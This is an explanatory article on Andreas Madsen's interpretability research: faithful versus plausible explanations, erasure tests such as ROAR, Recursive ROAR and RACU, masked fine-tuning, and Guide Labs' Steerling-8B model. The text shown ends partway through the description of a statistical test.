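# Andreas Madsen on faithful explanations and a new paradigm for interpretability

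## Andreas Madsen's career and what a faithful explanation is

Andreas Madsen is a machine learning researcher who works on interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks to people. Most of his work concerns how hard it is to tell whether an explanation that sounds right correctly describes the network. He wrote his PhD thesis on this problem at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and in 2025 he joined Guide Labs, a company that builds AI systems meant to be interpretable.

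In that thesis, *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing* (2024), Madsen uses an example from hiring to argue that explanations are needed. A hospital wanted people to type patient data into a computer, but its automated filter accepted only candidates with computer programming experience. The example comes from Joseph Fuller, who leads a Harvard project on the workforce. He described in *Companies Need More Workers. Why Do They Reject Millions of Résumés?* (2021) how hospitals scanned registered nurses' résumés for "computer programming" when they needed someone to do data entry. Fortune (2021) reported from the same research that hiring systems passed over retail clerks who had no floor-buffing experience.

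The usual check on automated decisions is a bias metric, which compares outcomes between groups, such as men and women. It can cover only attributes that somebody thought to record. Madsen notes that even data on gender, race or disability are often hard to get. Nobody would think to compute a metric for programming experience among typists, but a true explanation of a single rejection could have exposed that requirement at once. A metric is then useful for counting how many people missed out on a job because of the fault.

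The hospitals' software may have been just a keyword search, in which case anyone with access could have read the keyword. A neural network trained on past hiring decisions might learn the same requirement, but anyone inspecting it would find a very large set of numerical weights instead of a keyword list.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Madsen takes his definition of interpretability, the "ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...", from the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. An explanation can meet that definition and still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore distinguished faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a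 model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it. Researchers still use the two terms in this way. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds a third quality, utility, which is whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals.

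The slides of Madsen's thesis defence, *New faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing*, include the example "The movie was great. I really liked it." A sentiment model, which classifies text as positive or negative, gives this text a 94% chance of being positive. One common way to explain such a prediction is an importance measure, an algorithm that scores how much each input token (a word or piece of a word) mattered to the prediction. Most people would expect "great" and "liked" to score high.

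A direct way to get scores is to mask a token, replacing it with a placeholder so that the model cannot read it, and measure how much the prediction changes. In the slides' made-up figures, masking "The" lowers the prediction from 94% to 90%, and masking "movie" lowers it to 40%. This is odd because "movie" expresses no opinion. The drop could mean that the model relies on the word, or that the model handles the gap badly. If its training contained only whole sentences, a sentence with a masked word is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs it learned from, and the model's behaviour on it may be misleading.

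### Why people cannot label the correct explanation

In much of machine learning, researchers score a model against correct answers written by people. That does not work for explanations. Someone asked to underline the words that make the movie sentence positive will underline "great" and "liked", but those are a person's reasons, whereas the model's reasons lie in a computation too large for anyone to follow. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not need one. Human labels measure plausibility instead. In the hospital's case, an annotator asked why the filter had rejected a good typist would probably not have underlined the lack of programming experience, and so would have marked the one true explanation as a mistake.

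Testing whether explanations improve people's work doesn't help much in judging whether they are faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the model when it is right and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

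That leaves indirect tests. The most important one for Madsen's work is based on the expectation that removing a truly important token should change the prediction a good deal. Judging by the 40% for "movie", this test is harder to get right than it sounds, and Madsen spent much of his PhD making it trustworthy.

An explanation that people can use has to leave out most of the model's computation, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful. Madsen also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree.

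### From web software to interpretability research

Madsen took his bachelor's and master's degrees at the Technical University of Denmark. During those years he also contributed to Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript outside the browser, and became one of its core developers. He traces his interest in interpretability to the summer of 2015, when he worked on a prototype search engine for recruiters. He realised that even with a perfect model, a recruiter could still choose candidates out of prejudice. His eventual answer was to build a model that imitates the recruiter's choices, so that an explanation of the model would also explain the recruiter's bias. This works only if the explanation is faithful, since an unfaithful one could make a fair recruiter look biased or a biased one look fair.

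After graduating he worked for the software company NearForm, which sponsored most of the work on his first publication, and then continued as a freelancer and independent researcher. Chandar Lab's *Publications by Andreas Madsen* dates his PhD from September 2020 to December 2024 and lists Sarath Chandar and Siva Reddy as his supervisors. The degree is from Polytechnique Montréal. Besides running experiments, he wrote a survey of explanation methods and a position paper against the two main approaches to interpretability during those years. On 7 February 2025 Madsen announced that he had joined Guide Labs.

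Madsen published three papers before his PhD. In two of them he already looks inside a network for something its accuracy does not show, but neither paper tests whether an explanation is faithful.

### Visualizing memorization in RNNs

Madsen (2019), in *Visualizing memorization in RNNs*, an article for the online journal Distill, compared recurrent neural networks (RNNs). Such a network reads text one character at a time and carries a running record forward from step to step. In the simplest version the training signal from early characters fades away, and the network learns to ignore them. Researchers have designed several replacements for the repeating part of the network, the recurrent unit, to prevent this. Madsen tested three:

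- the long short-term memory unit (LSTM), which has an internal memory
- the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which manages without one
- the Nested LSTM, then quite new, which uses a second LSTM to update the memory of the first, in the hope of remembering for longer.

The task was autocomplete. After each character, the network predicts the whole word that the user is typing. It starts at the space before the word, when it has only the earlier text to go on. On the test data, the GRU network was right 52.01% of the time, the LSTM 51.40% and the Nested LSTM 47.10%. The GRU and the LSTM are close in accuracy, but accuracy doesn't separate remembering the sentence from completing a partly typed word. The network can complete "gramm" without remembering the sentence, but it needs that memory to guess the same word from "g".

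To see which earlier characters each network depended on, Madsen used the gradient. This is a slope: it measures how much an output would change if an input changed by a tiny amount. A character is not a quantity that one can nudge, so the network receives it as a list of zeros with a single one in the position for that character, and the method treats the entries as if they could vary smoothly. That yields one slope per entry, and the method boils the list down to its overall size. In his thesis Madsen writes the same idea as an importance measure for words:

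E(x, c) = ‖∇ₓ p(c | x)‖

Here x is the input, p(c | x) is the model's probability for the answer c, and the double bars denote the size of the gradient, computed separately for each token. (The Distill article uses the network's raw score for the correct word instead of the probability.) Because the size is never negative, the measure cannot distinguish a token that makes the answer more likely from one that makes it less likely.

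Madsen coloured the earlier text by the size of these gradients, and the networks no longer looked alike. The word "grammar" occurs twice in one passage. The first time, no network suggested it from fewer than four letters. The second time, the GRU needed one letter, and the LSTM and Nested LSTM again needed four. Given the first two letters of "learning", the Nested LSTM barely used the earlier text and suggested common words beginning with "l", while the GRU showed a strong connection to the earlier word "advanced" and suggested "learning". The LSTM's strangest result was on "schools", where its gradients were large across almost the whole sentence but its suggestions were far off. Madsen took this to mean that the LSTM could retain information over a long stretch of text without being able to interpret it.

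These are single examples, and Madsen warns that they may not carry over to other data or settings. He also measured accuracy by how many letters of the word the network had already seen. The GRU did better when it had to rely on context, and the LSTM did better when it had seen most of the word, which explains why their overall scores were nearly equal. This result is firmer than the examples and does not use gradients.

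The reading of "schools", by contrast, is valid only if large gradients mean that the LSTM was using those words, and the article doesn't test whether they do. The usual argument for the gradient is that in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, the gradient equals the weights, which are plainly the right explanation. Madsen later wrote in his thesis that this argument guarantees nothing for more complicated models. The gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the input, and an input can matter even where the gradient is zero. Variants of the method multiply the gradient by the input, or average it over a series of steps from an empty sentence to the real one. Madsen tested explanations of this kind during his PhD.

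### Neural Arithmetic Units

Neural networks are poor at exact arithmetic. One that has learned to multiply numbers between 1 and 2 will often fail on numbers between 2 and 6, because it has fitted a curve to its examples instead of learning the operation. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (Trask, Hill and colleagues, 2018) proposed a component, NALU, with arithmetic built in. It has one part for addition and subtraction, another for multiplication and division, and a learned gate that chooses between them.

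In *Neural Arithmetic Units*, a 2020 paper for the machine learning conference ICLR, Madsen and Alexander Rosenberg Johansen found that NALU often failed to learn, and worked out why. The gate settled on one part more or less at random, and if that was the wrong part, the right one received no training signal. The multiplying part worked by adding logarithms, which loses the sign of the inputs. It also allowed division, and dividing by an input close to zero, as is typical in a freshly initialised network, makes the output explode. There was probably no good way to set the starting weights for multiplication, and this problem grew with the number of inputs.

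Their replacement consists of two separate units. The addition unit is a weighted sum whose weights must stay between −1 and 1. During training a penalty pushes each weight towards −1, 0 or 1, so that the unit ends up subtracting an input, ignoring it or adding it. The multiplication unit keeps its weights between 0 and 1, with a similar penalty, and computes

z = (w₁x₁ + 1 − w₁) × (w₂x₂ + 1 − w₂) × …

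With inputs 3, 5 and 2 and weights 1, 0 and 1, the factors are 1·3 + 1 − 1 = 3, 0·5 + 1 − 0 = 1 and 1·2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and their product is 6. The weight of 0 turns the 5 into a 1, which leaves the product unchanged, whereas an ordinary weighted product would be 0. The penalty matters because a weight of 0.5 on the 5 would make the middle factor 3 and the result 18, which is not the product of any selection of the inputs. The unit can handle negative inputs, but it cannot divide.

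In the main experiment each network received 100 numbers and had to learn to add up two stretches of them and then combine the two sums. Training used numbers between 1 and 2, testing numbers between 2 and 6. Madsen and Johansen repeated each run with 100 random starts and counted how often the network came acceptably close to a perfect solution:

| Operation | New unit | NALU's own part for the operation | Full NALU |
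|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 98% | 31% | 0% |
| Addition | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| Subtraction | 100% | 100% | 14% |

The fair comparison is with NALU's separate parts, because the experimenters had chosen the operation in advance for both. The full NALU had to learn which operation to use. Madsen and Johansen did not solve that problem. When they added a gate to their own units, it behaved almost as randomly as NALU's. The real gain is therefore in multiplication, from 31% to 98%.

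Once the weights have settled at 0 or 1, they show which inputs the unit multiplies, but the network around it is not as easy to interpret. In a further experiment, an ordinary image network read handwritten digits and passed them to the multiplication unit, which had to learn their product. The combined network could reach the right answer in an unintended way. For example, the image network could output 81 for a nine and the unit could give it a weight of 0.1, since 0.1·81 + 1 − 0.1 = 9. Madsen and Johansen had to add another penalty to prevent this.

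## Madsen's case against the two main approaches to interpretability

Most explanations of neural networks are either post-hoc or intrinsic. Researchers compute post-hoc explanations after training, for models that weren't designed to be explained, as Madsen did when he took gradients from his recurrent networks. Intrinsic explanations come from architectures designed to provide them. Early in his PhD, Madsen wrote a sympathetic survey of post-hoc methods, but by 2024 he was arguing that neither approach had succeeded.

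### The case for explaining a model after training

In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of methods for language models, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) begin their case for post-hoc methods with accountability. When a model has already harmed someone, a court needs to know why that particular model failed, and a better-designed replacement can't be used to explain that failure. Post-hoc methods also suit banks' audits, which take place after a model is built. They can't reduce a model's accuracy, because they leave it unchanged. Many of them work on almost any neural network, whereas an intrinsic model usually needs a new design for each task, which companies rarely develop.

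The survey sorts methods by what they communicate and by how much information about the model they need. One of its invented examples is a negative review, "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", to which the model gives only an 18% chance of being negative. An explanation by input features would pick out the tokens most responsible for the mistake. An explanation by influential examples would identify the training reviews that led to it, and a counterfactual would be a similar review that the model puts in the opposite class. A more abstract explanation might be a written sentence, or a set of rules summarising the whole model. Some methods only send the model inputs and read its outputs, while others need the training data, the gradients or every weight.

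Abstract explanations are easier to understand, but they leave more room for error and may reflect the model less well. A printout of all the weights is complete, but a person can't learn anything useful from reading it. Madsen and colleagues accept this trade-off as unavoidable because people want an explanation to select one or two causes from many.

### Rudin's case for models designed to be interpretable

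Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued the opposite in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). If an explanation matched a model on every input, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes one decision in ten, and the people affected can't tell which ones.

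Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did, and anyone can check them. This is strong evidence for her claim when the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as age and criminal record, but weaker evidence for text, where a single word means little by itself and no short list of rules comes close to the accuracy of a neural network.

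### The argument for a new paradigm

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) treat the two approaches as paradigms, which the historian of science Thomas Kuhn defined as achievements that, for a time, give a community its model problems and solutions. In the 17th century, Newton thought light was a particle and Huygens thought it was a wave. Physicists now use both descriptions. Mathematicians once split over Cantor's infinities, and both sides turned out to be wrong, those who rejected the infinities and those who hoped to prove every mathematical truth from his set theory. Madsen and his co-authors conclude that interpretability researchers should stop arguing over which approach is right and look for new directions.

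The history is only an analogy, and other disputes ended with one side winning. Chemists, for example, replaced the phlogiston theory with the oxygen theory rather than merging the two. The argument depends on whether both approaches have failed.

Madsen and colleagues' first objection to the intrinsic approach is that most companies lack the expertise to develop their own interpretable models, so they are left to choose between a decision tree, which is not accurate enough, and an off-the-shelf language model, which is not interpretable. Their second is that designers often make only part of a model interpretable. Attention, for instance, takes a weighted sum of a network's intermediate results, and many researchers read the weights as the importance of the words. But in the older models in question, a recurrent network has already mixed information between positions, so a high weight at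 "movie" may reflect something the network read earlier.

Neural modular networks have the same problem. They answer a question about a text by assembling a small program, such as find-max-num(filter(find())). A person can read the program, but each step is itself a neural network, with little guarantee that "filter" really filters.

Madsen's complaint about the post-hoc approach is that researchers keep proposing methods that others then debunk. Importance measures disagree with one another even though they are all supposed to describe the model faithfully, and their faithfulness varies with the model and the task. Probing has fared no better. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal state. Researchers found that probes did about as well on untrained networks, so a probe's success is weak evidence of what a network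 has learned.

The position paper also cites a theorem as a sign that faithful post-hoc importance measures may be impossible. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved the theorem, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, only for methods that are both linear and complete. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. It is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on a neutral baseline. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, is one such method.

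A model f with a single input x shows the difficulty. Completeness forces the score to be

score = f(x) − f(baseline)

Suppose two models both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x, but a slight increase in x raises one model's output and lowers the other's. The two models still get the same score. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for models as flexible as neural networks, someone who uses such scores to infer this kind of behaviour may do no better than by guessing.

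The theorem does not cover every post-hoc method, and in this example the score correctly gives the effect of replacing x with the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model on it directly. Their advice supports Madsen's demand for measurement better than it supports giving up on post-hoc explanations. Madsen also argues that without guarantees, nobody could recognise a faithful post-hoc method if one appeared, but this argument is much weaker once a reliable test exists.

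### Three alternatives

The position paper offers three directions, mainly to show that alternatives are possible. All of them keep general-purpose networks but train them with explanation in mind:

| Alternative | Where the explanation comes from | The belief it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to explain faithfully | A separate algorithm or model, which the predicting model learns to respect | The approximate measure of faithfulness used in training is good enough |
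| Faithfulness measurable models | A search for the explanation that scores best on a test built into the model | Such a search is computationally affordable |
| Self-explaining models | The model itself, alongside its answer | A model can learn to describe its own reasoning accurately |

Each also assumes that the extra training does not make the predictions worse.

Early attempts to train models to explain faithfully went wrong. One network (the explainer) chose a few words from the input, and a second network made the prediction from those words alone. If the prediction was right, the chosen words seemed to be the reason for it. But researchers trained the two networks together, and *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani et al., 2021) showed that this lets them develop a code. For example, the explainer could read a whole review, work out whether it is positive or negative, and pass on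 only the first word if it is positive and only the last word if it is negative. The second network would learn this code and always predict correctly. If a positive review began with "The", the explanation would then be that the review was positive because of "The". The explainer would have made the real decision, and the explanation wouldn't show how.

The remedy is to train the predicting network separately, so that it never learns the code. Madsen and colleagues warn that the explainer may still fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

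Madsen's own work in 2024 belongs to the second alternative. He trained models on partly masked text so that masking a word became a fair test of its importance. The position paper is much more pessimistic about self-explaining models. These models learn to explain themselves from examples that people write, so the training rewards plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful.

### What the argument leaves out

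The position paper gives one short paragraph to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what each part of a network does, in its discussion of the reasons for wanting explanations. It does criticise one of the field's techniques, generating the image that most activates a neuron. These images look convincing, but studies found that they did not help people work out what the neuron does.

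Interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey also uses Kuhn in *Mech Interp Is Not Pre-Paradigmatic* (2025), but he describes a succession of paradigms. Researchers first looked for meaning in single neurons and the circuits that connect them. They ran into trouble because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers then proposed that a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons. To separate these features, they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal state as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. Sharkey thinks this approach is now in crisis too. He suggests taking apart the network's weights instead of its activity, and he has contributed to this work.

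All of this is post-hoc by Madsen's definition, and some of it fits his cycle. In recent experiments, sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts produced different features, and random autoencoders matched trained ones on some tests. But in Sharkey's account, each failure changed what researchers looked for next. The position paper's argument barely allows for that kind of progress within an approach.

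### Steerling-8B

A model from Madsen's own employer, Guide Labs, now challenges the complaint that intrinsic models are uncompetitive or only partly interpretable. The company announced the language model, which has 8 billion parameters, in *Steerling-8B* (February 2026) and said it could trace any output to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), first released that June, describes how it works. Madsen led the final stage of training, which taught the model to follow instructions, and helped devise the attention scheme. Aya Abdelsalam Ismail led the design of the concept module and the scaling experiments.

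Steerling is a diffusion language model. In training it sees text with a random share of the tokens masked and learns to fill them in, and it writes by filling in blocks of 64 masked tokens. Just before the output, the network holds a list of numbers for each position, its hidden state h. The concept module splits this into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the contributions from 33,732 known concepts, such as Mediterranean cuisine or state elections, which an automatic system had labelled in the training text. The second part, u, comes from 101,196 further concepts that the network forms without labels, and ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the score of any candidate token y splits in the same way:

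score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y stands for the output layer's weights for y. Each concept's share of the score can then be read off exactly.

The equation is exact because ε is defined as the remainder, so it would hold even if k and u were random. The explanation's value depends on how large the remainder is and whether the concepts' names are right. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the scores, but this figure includes the unlabelled concepts and is based on the sizes of contributions, ignoring their signs. If the known concepts contributed +5, the unlabelled ones −5 and the remainder +1, concepts would account for 91% by this measure, even though their contributions cancel out and the final score of 1 equals the remainder.

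Guide Labs removed the remainder from the finished model and saw only small drops on several benchmarks, which is some better evidence that the remainder matters little to that model. But a smaller model trained without any remainder did clearly worse, scoring about 31% instead of 36% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, and the company kept the remainder.

### What interpretability cost in performance

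To find out whether the concept module makes models worse as they grow, the team trained diffusion models and ordinary next-token models of many sizes, with and without it. They report that the module makes models slightly worse, by an amount that stays fixed over a thousandfold range of computing power. But their sweeps covered only a factor of 31 with the module, from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, and a factor of 17 without it. Steerling took 7.6 × 10²² operations, and its comparisons at full size are with other organisations' models, not with an otherwise identical model that lacks the module.

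The fitted rates of improvement differ between the two sets of models, although Guide Labs describes them as the same, with a small constant gap. For each tenfold increase in computing power, the error in predicting text fell by about 13% in ordinary next-token models and 15% in those with concepts. For diffusion models, the figures were 11% and 15%. The paper attributes the difference to the concept library's fixed size, which affects small models most. The library makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling. This explanation is plausible, and nothing here suggests a growing penalty. But the gap was still changing over the range tested, so the experiments don't establish what it will be in much larger models.

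The small models predicted Steerling's error fairly well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72. They were less reliable for predicting how well Steerling separates known from unlabelled concepts, where lower scores are better. One formula predicted 2.16 and another, which fitted the small models more closely, predicted 0.62, but the actual score was 1.55.

On standard benchmarks Steerling beats some older models of its size and loses to others:

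| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling | Average, base model | Average, after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

The two averages cover different sets of tests. LLaDA, also a diffusion model, is the closest match. It is 10 points ahead before instruction training and 21 after. The concept module may not be the cause, because Steerling's main training run included little mathematics or code, and the later stage that added more was much shorter. Intrinsic models are more competitive than Madsen suggested in 2024, but they are still some way behind the best models of the same size.

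### Whether Steerling's explanations meet Madsen's standard

The position paper would praise anyone who chooses an intrinsic model, "as long as they also measure the faithfulness of the explanations". The Steerling paper turns this into a definition. An explanation has to predict how the output will change when somebody alters the model or its input:

|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the error one is willing to accept. The alteration must also be of a kind that the model met in training.

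Researchers can predict exactly how a change inside the concept module will affect the token's score, because the calculation is simple addition. But this doesn't explain why the concept was active. The layers below the module are an ordinary opaque network, so Madsen's objection to attention applies here too. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

A concept's name can also be misleading. In their own example, a concept called "sports" might carry hidden information about gender, so its contribution would be numerically right but its label incomplete. A language model rated how well concepts' names matched the words the concepts promote, with an average score of 3.77 out of 5. Human raters preferred the names to ones written by other people, but they were judging words from the labelled text, not how Steerling works.

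Researchers have already begun to rely on these explanations. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) used them to study why Steerling became more overconfident when its prompt contained certain medical examples. The concepts whose contributions changed most were mainly about procedures and general reasoning, not medicine. This finding is misleading unless the labels accurately describe what the concepts encode.

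The link to training data is weaker. In February Guide Labs wrote of the training data that "drove the output", but the later paper claims only to find similar passages. The similarity also depends partly on a different model, which produced the index of training text. A further network translates Steerling's internal state into that model's terms.

Steerling is trained to handle masked tokens in the prompt, as Madsen had asked for. He led its instruction training, during which the team kept masking tokens in the user's messages as well as in the answers, so that masking would remain a fair test. However, Steerling's scores for prompt words come from Integrated Gradients, which uses blends of the mask and the real token, and the model was never trained on blends. The paper's four interpretability metrics all concern the concept module. None measures whether masking the highest-scoring words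 in a prompt changes the output more than masking others, although Steerling's training makes that test easy to run.

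## Measuring whether highlighted words matter to the model

The most common check on an importance measure is the erasure test. If the tokens that a measure ranks highest matter to a model, masking them should hurt its predictions more than masking the same number of random tokens. But a model that has never learned to handle masked text may do badly whichever tokens are masked, as in Madsen's "movie" example.

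Madsen has tried two ways around this problem. The first works on any type of model that researchers have the resources to train repeatedly. The second requires them to prepare the model before using it. By the time he wrote his thesis, Madsen held that the erasure test can be applied only to some models.

### Removing information and retraining

Unfamiliar input can sharply lower a model's accuracy, and the effect is clearest with images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a network that classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a flat colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived, so the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained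 on such pictures.

They therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Researchers score every pixel, replace the top-ranked ones in both the training and the test images, train a new network from scratch and measure its accuracy. They repeat this with more pixels removed, and again with randomly chosen pixels. If the importance measure is good, accuracy should fall faster than with random removal. Plain gradients failed this test, but two methods that combine many noisy versions of a score did far better than random selection.

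A faithful measure can still fail this test if the data are redundant. Suppose a sentiment model relies on "great" in "The movie is great. I really liked it." A faithful measure ranks "great" first and gives "liked" a low score, because the model barely uses it. When researchers remove "great" and retrain the model, it learns to use "liked" and stays accurate, so they can't tell whether the explanation was wrong or the text was redundant.

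Andreas Madsen, Nicholas Meade, Vaibhav Adlakha and Siva Reddy solved this with Recursive ROAR, in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021, published 2022). After masking "great" and retraining, they compute the importance scores again on the new model. If the measure is faithful, "liked" now ranks near the top, and they mask it next.

They checked the method on artificial data with 16 inputs, four of which carried the same information. Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as removing those four first, which is the correct order, and ROAR did worse. In a set of real hospital records, which averaged about 2,200 tokens and had many redundancies, the gradient looked faithful only under Recursive ROAR.

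### A single score for the erasure test

The test produces a curve of performance against the share of tokens masked. To sum it up in one number, Madsen and colleagues take the area between the random curve and the explanation's curve, and divide it by the area for an ideal explanation. They assume that an ideal explanation would bring performance down to its level at 100% masking straight away. The result is RACU, the relative area between curves:

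RACU = Σ ½ Δxᵢ (Δpᵢ + Δpᵢ₊₁) / Σ ½ Δxᵢ (Δbᵢ + Δbᵢ₊₁)

Here Δxᵢ is the step from one masking level to the next. Δpᵢ is the random performance minus the explanation's performance at level i, and Δbᵢ is the random performance minus its own final value. An invented example with three levels:

| Share masked | Random masking | Masking by explanation | Δp | Δb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 |
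| 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Each step is 0.5, so the numerator is ½·0.5·(0 + 0.20) + ½·0.5·(0.20 + 0) = 0.10 and the denominator is ½·0.5·(0.40 + 0.30) + ½·0.5·(0.30 + 0) = 0.25. RACU is 0.10/0.25, or 40%. A score of zero means the explanation did no better than choosing words at random, and a negative score means it did worse.

### Faithfulness varied with the model and the task

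Madsen and colleagues tested four importance measures on eight datasets and two architectures. One architecture was an LSTM with attention, and the other was RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in masked words. The measures were attention (for the LSTM only), the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradient.

Integrated gradient is meant to fix a weakness of the plain gradient, which can be zero even where an input matters. For example, if an output equals x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1, the gradient at x = 2 is 0. Integrated gradient instead averages the gradient along the path from a baseline, here 0, to x = 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives 1, which is how much the input raised the output.

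Some of the RACU scores:

| Dataset | Measure | LSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | Gradient | 18.7% | 50.7% |
| | Integrated gradient | −13.9% | 56.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Gradient | 3.1% | 25.4% |
| | Integrated gradient | 32.5% | 35.1% |
| bAbI-3 (artificial puzzles) | Gradient | 73.0% | 34.0% |
| | Integrated gradient | 25.9% | −27.9% |

No measure was best for every model and dataset. On SNLI, integrated gradient was worse than random with the LSTM but the best measure with RoBERTa. It takes about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient and often wasn't more faithful. Attention, which earlier studies had judged unfaithful, was among the best measures for the LSTM on most datasets. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no measure can be recommended in general and that researchers have to test each combination of model and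 task.

The two models do differ on SNLI, but the percentages exaggerate the difference. The researchers masked only the first of the two sentences, and the LSTM still scored 67% from the second alone, against 78% with both. RACU divides by an area that can hardly exceed those 11 points, so the LSTM's −13.9% is an average gap of at most about 1.5 points. For RoBERTa the range is 20 points, so its 56.7% is an average gap of at most about 11 points.

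The rankings also depended on how many tokens the researchers masked at each step. They normally masked 10% at a time to limit the number of models they had to train. As a check, they also masked one token at a time, up to ten. With these smaller steps, integrated gradient went from best to worst on IMDB for the LSTM, and from worst to among the best on the bAbI puzzles. Madsen and colleagues write that their conclusions still hold. Their general conclusion does, because faithfulness varied with the task in both versions, but the experiments don't show which measure is best on a given task. Ten tokens is only about 5% of an average IMDB review, so the two versions may be measuring different parts of the ranking.

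### What retraining distorts

The importance scores explain the correct answer, so masking the words they rank highly can reveal that answer. Suppose "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews, and a measure ranks it highly there but not in negative reviews. Masking then removes "and" only from the positive reviews, and a retrained model can learn that any review still containing "and" is negative. Its performance may rise even though it has less text, as RoBERTa's did on bAbI-3 at 60% masking. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leakage can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but cannot make it look more faithful.

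Retraining also produces a different model from the one being explained. If a bank checks the explanations of its loan model this way, it learns only how well such explanations tend to work for models with the same architecture trained on the same task.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop) proved in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that retraining can give an uninformative explanation a better score than a truthful one. Their proof uses two inputs, of which only the first determines the right answer. Suppose a bad model relies on the second. A truthful explanation points to the second input, but when researchers remove that input and retrain, the new model uses the first and makes no mistakes, so the explanation gets a bad score. An explanation that always points to the first input, whatever the model does, gets a perfect score.

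In experiments on images, blurring the importance scores improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add any information about the model. Blurring makes the removed pixels clump together, and a solid patch can hide a whole part of an object. The experiments did not cover text or Recursive ROAR. In the example with two inputs, Recursive ROAR would remove the first input at the next step, once the importance scores reflected the new model's reliance on it, but the truthful explanation would already have scored worse.

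### Training a model to read masked text

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, eliminated the retraining. An erasure test requires a model to handle text with anywhere from 0% to 100% of its tokens masked. RoBERTa was trained on masked text, but with only about 15% of the tokens masked, and it may lose even that ability during ordinary fine-tuning.

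Their method, masked fine-tuning, leaves half of every training batch intact so that the model stays good at its normal task. For each text in the other half, they pick a random rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens, also chosen at random. They use both an intact and a masked copy of the validation data to decide when to stop training.

Across 16 datasets, the models performed as well on ordinary text as models with standard fine-tuning. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and on two bAbI tasks up to three of five runs of the larger RoBERTa were unstable. Both halves of the batch were necessary, since models trained only on masked texts got worse at the normal task, and those trained without any did worse on fully masked text than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

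Random gaps are not the same as gaps in the places that an explanation picks out, so the next step is a statistical test of whether the model finds those inputs unusual:

1. The researchers run randomly masked validation texts through the model and record the values of its internal activations.
2. They mask the test texts according to the explanation and calculate how extreme the activations are compared with the recorded ones.
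3. They combine the results into one p-value for the test set. Below 5%, they treat the inputs as out-of-distribution.

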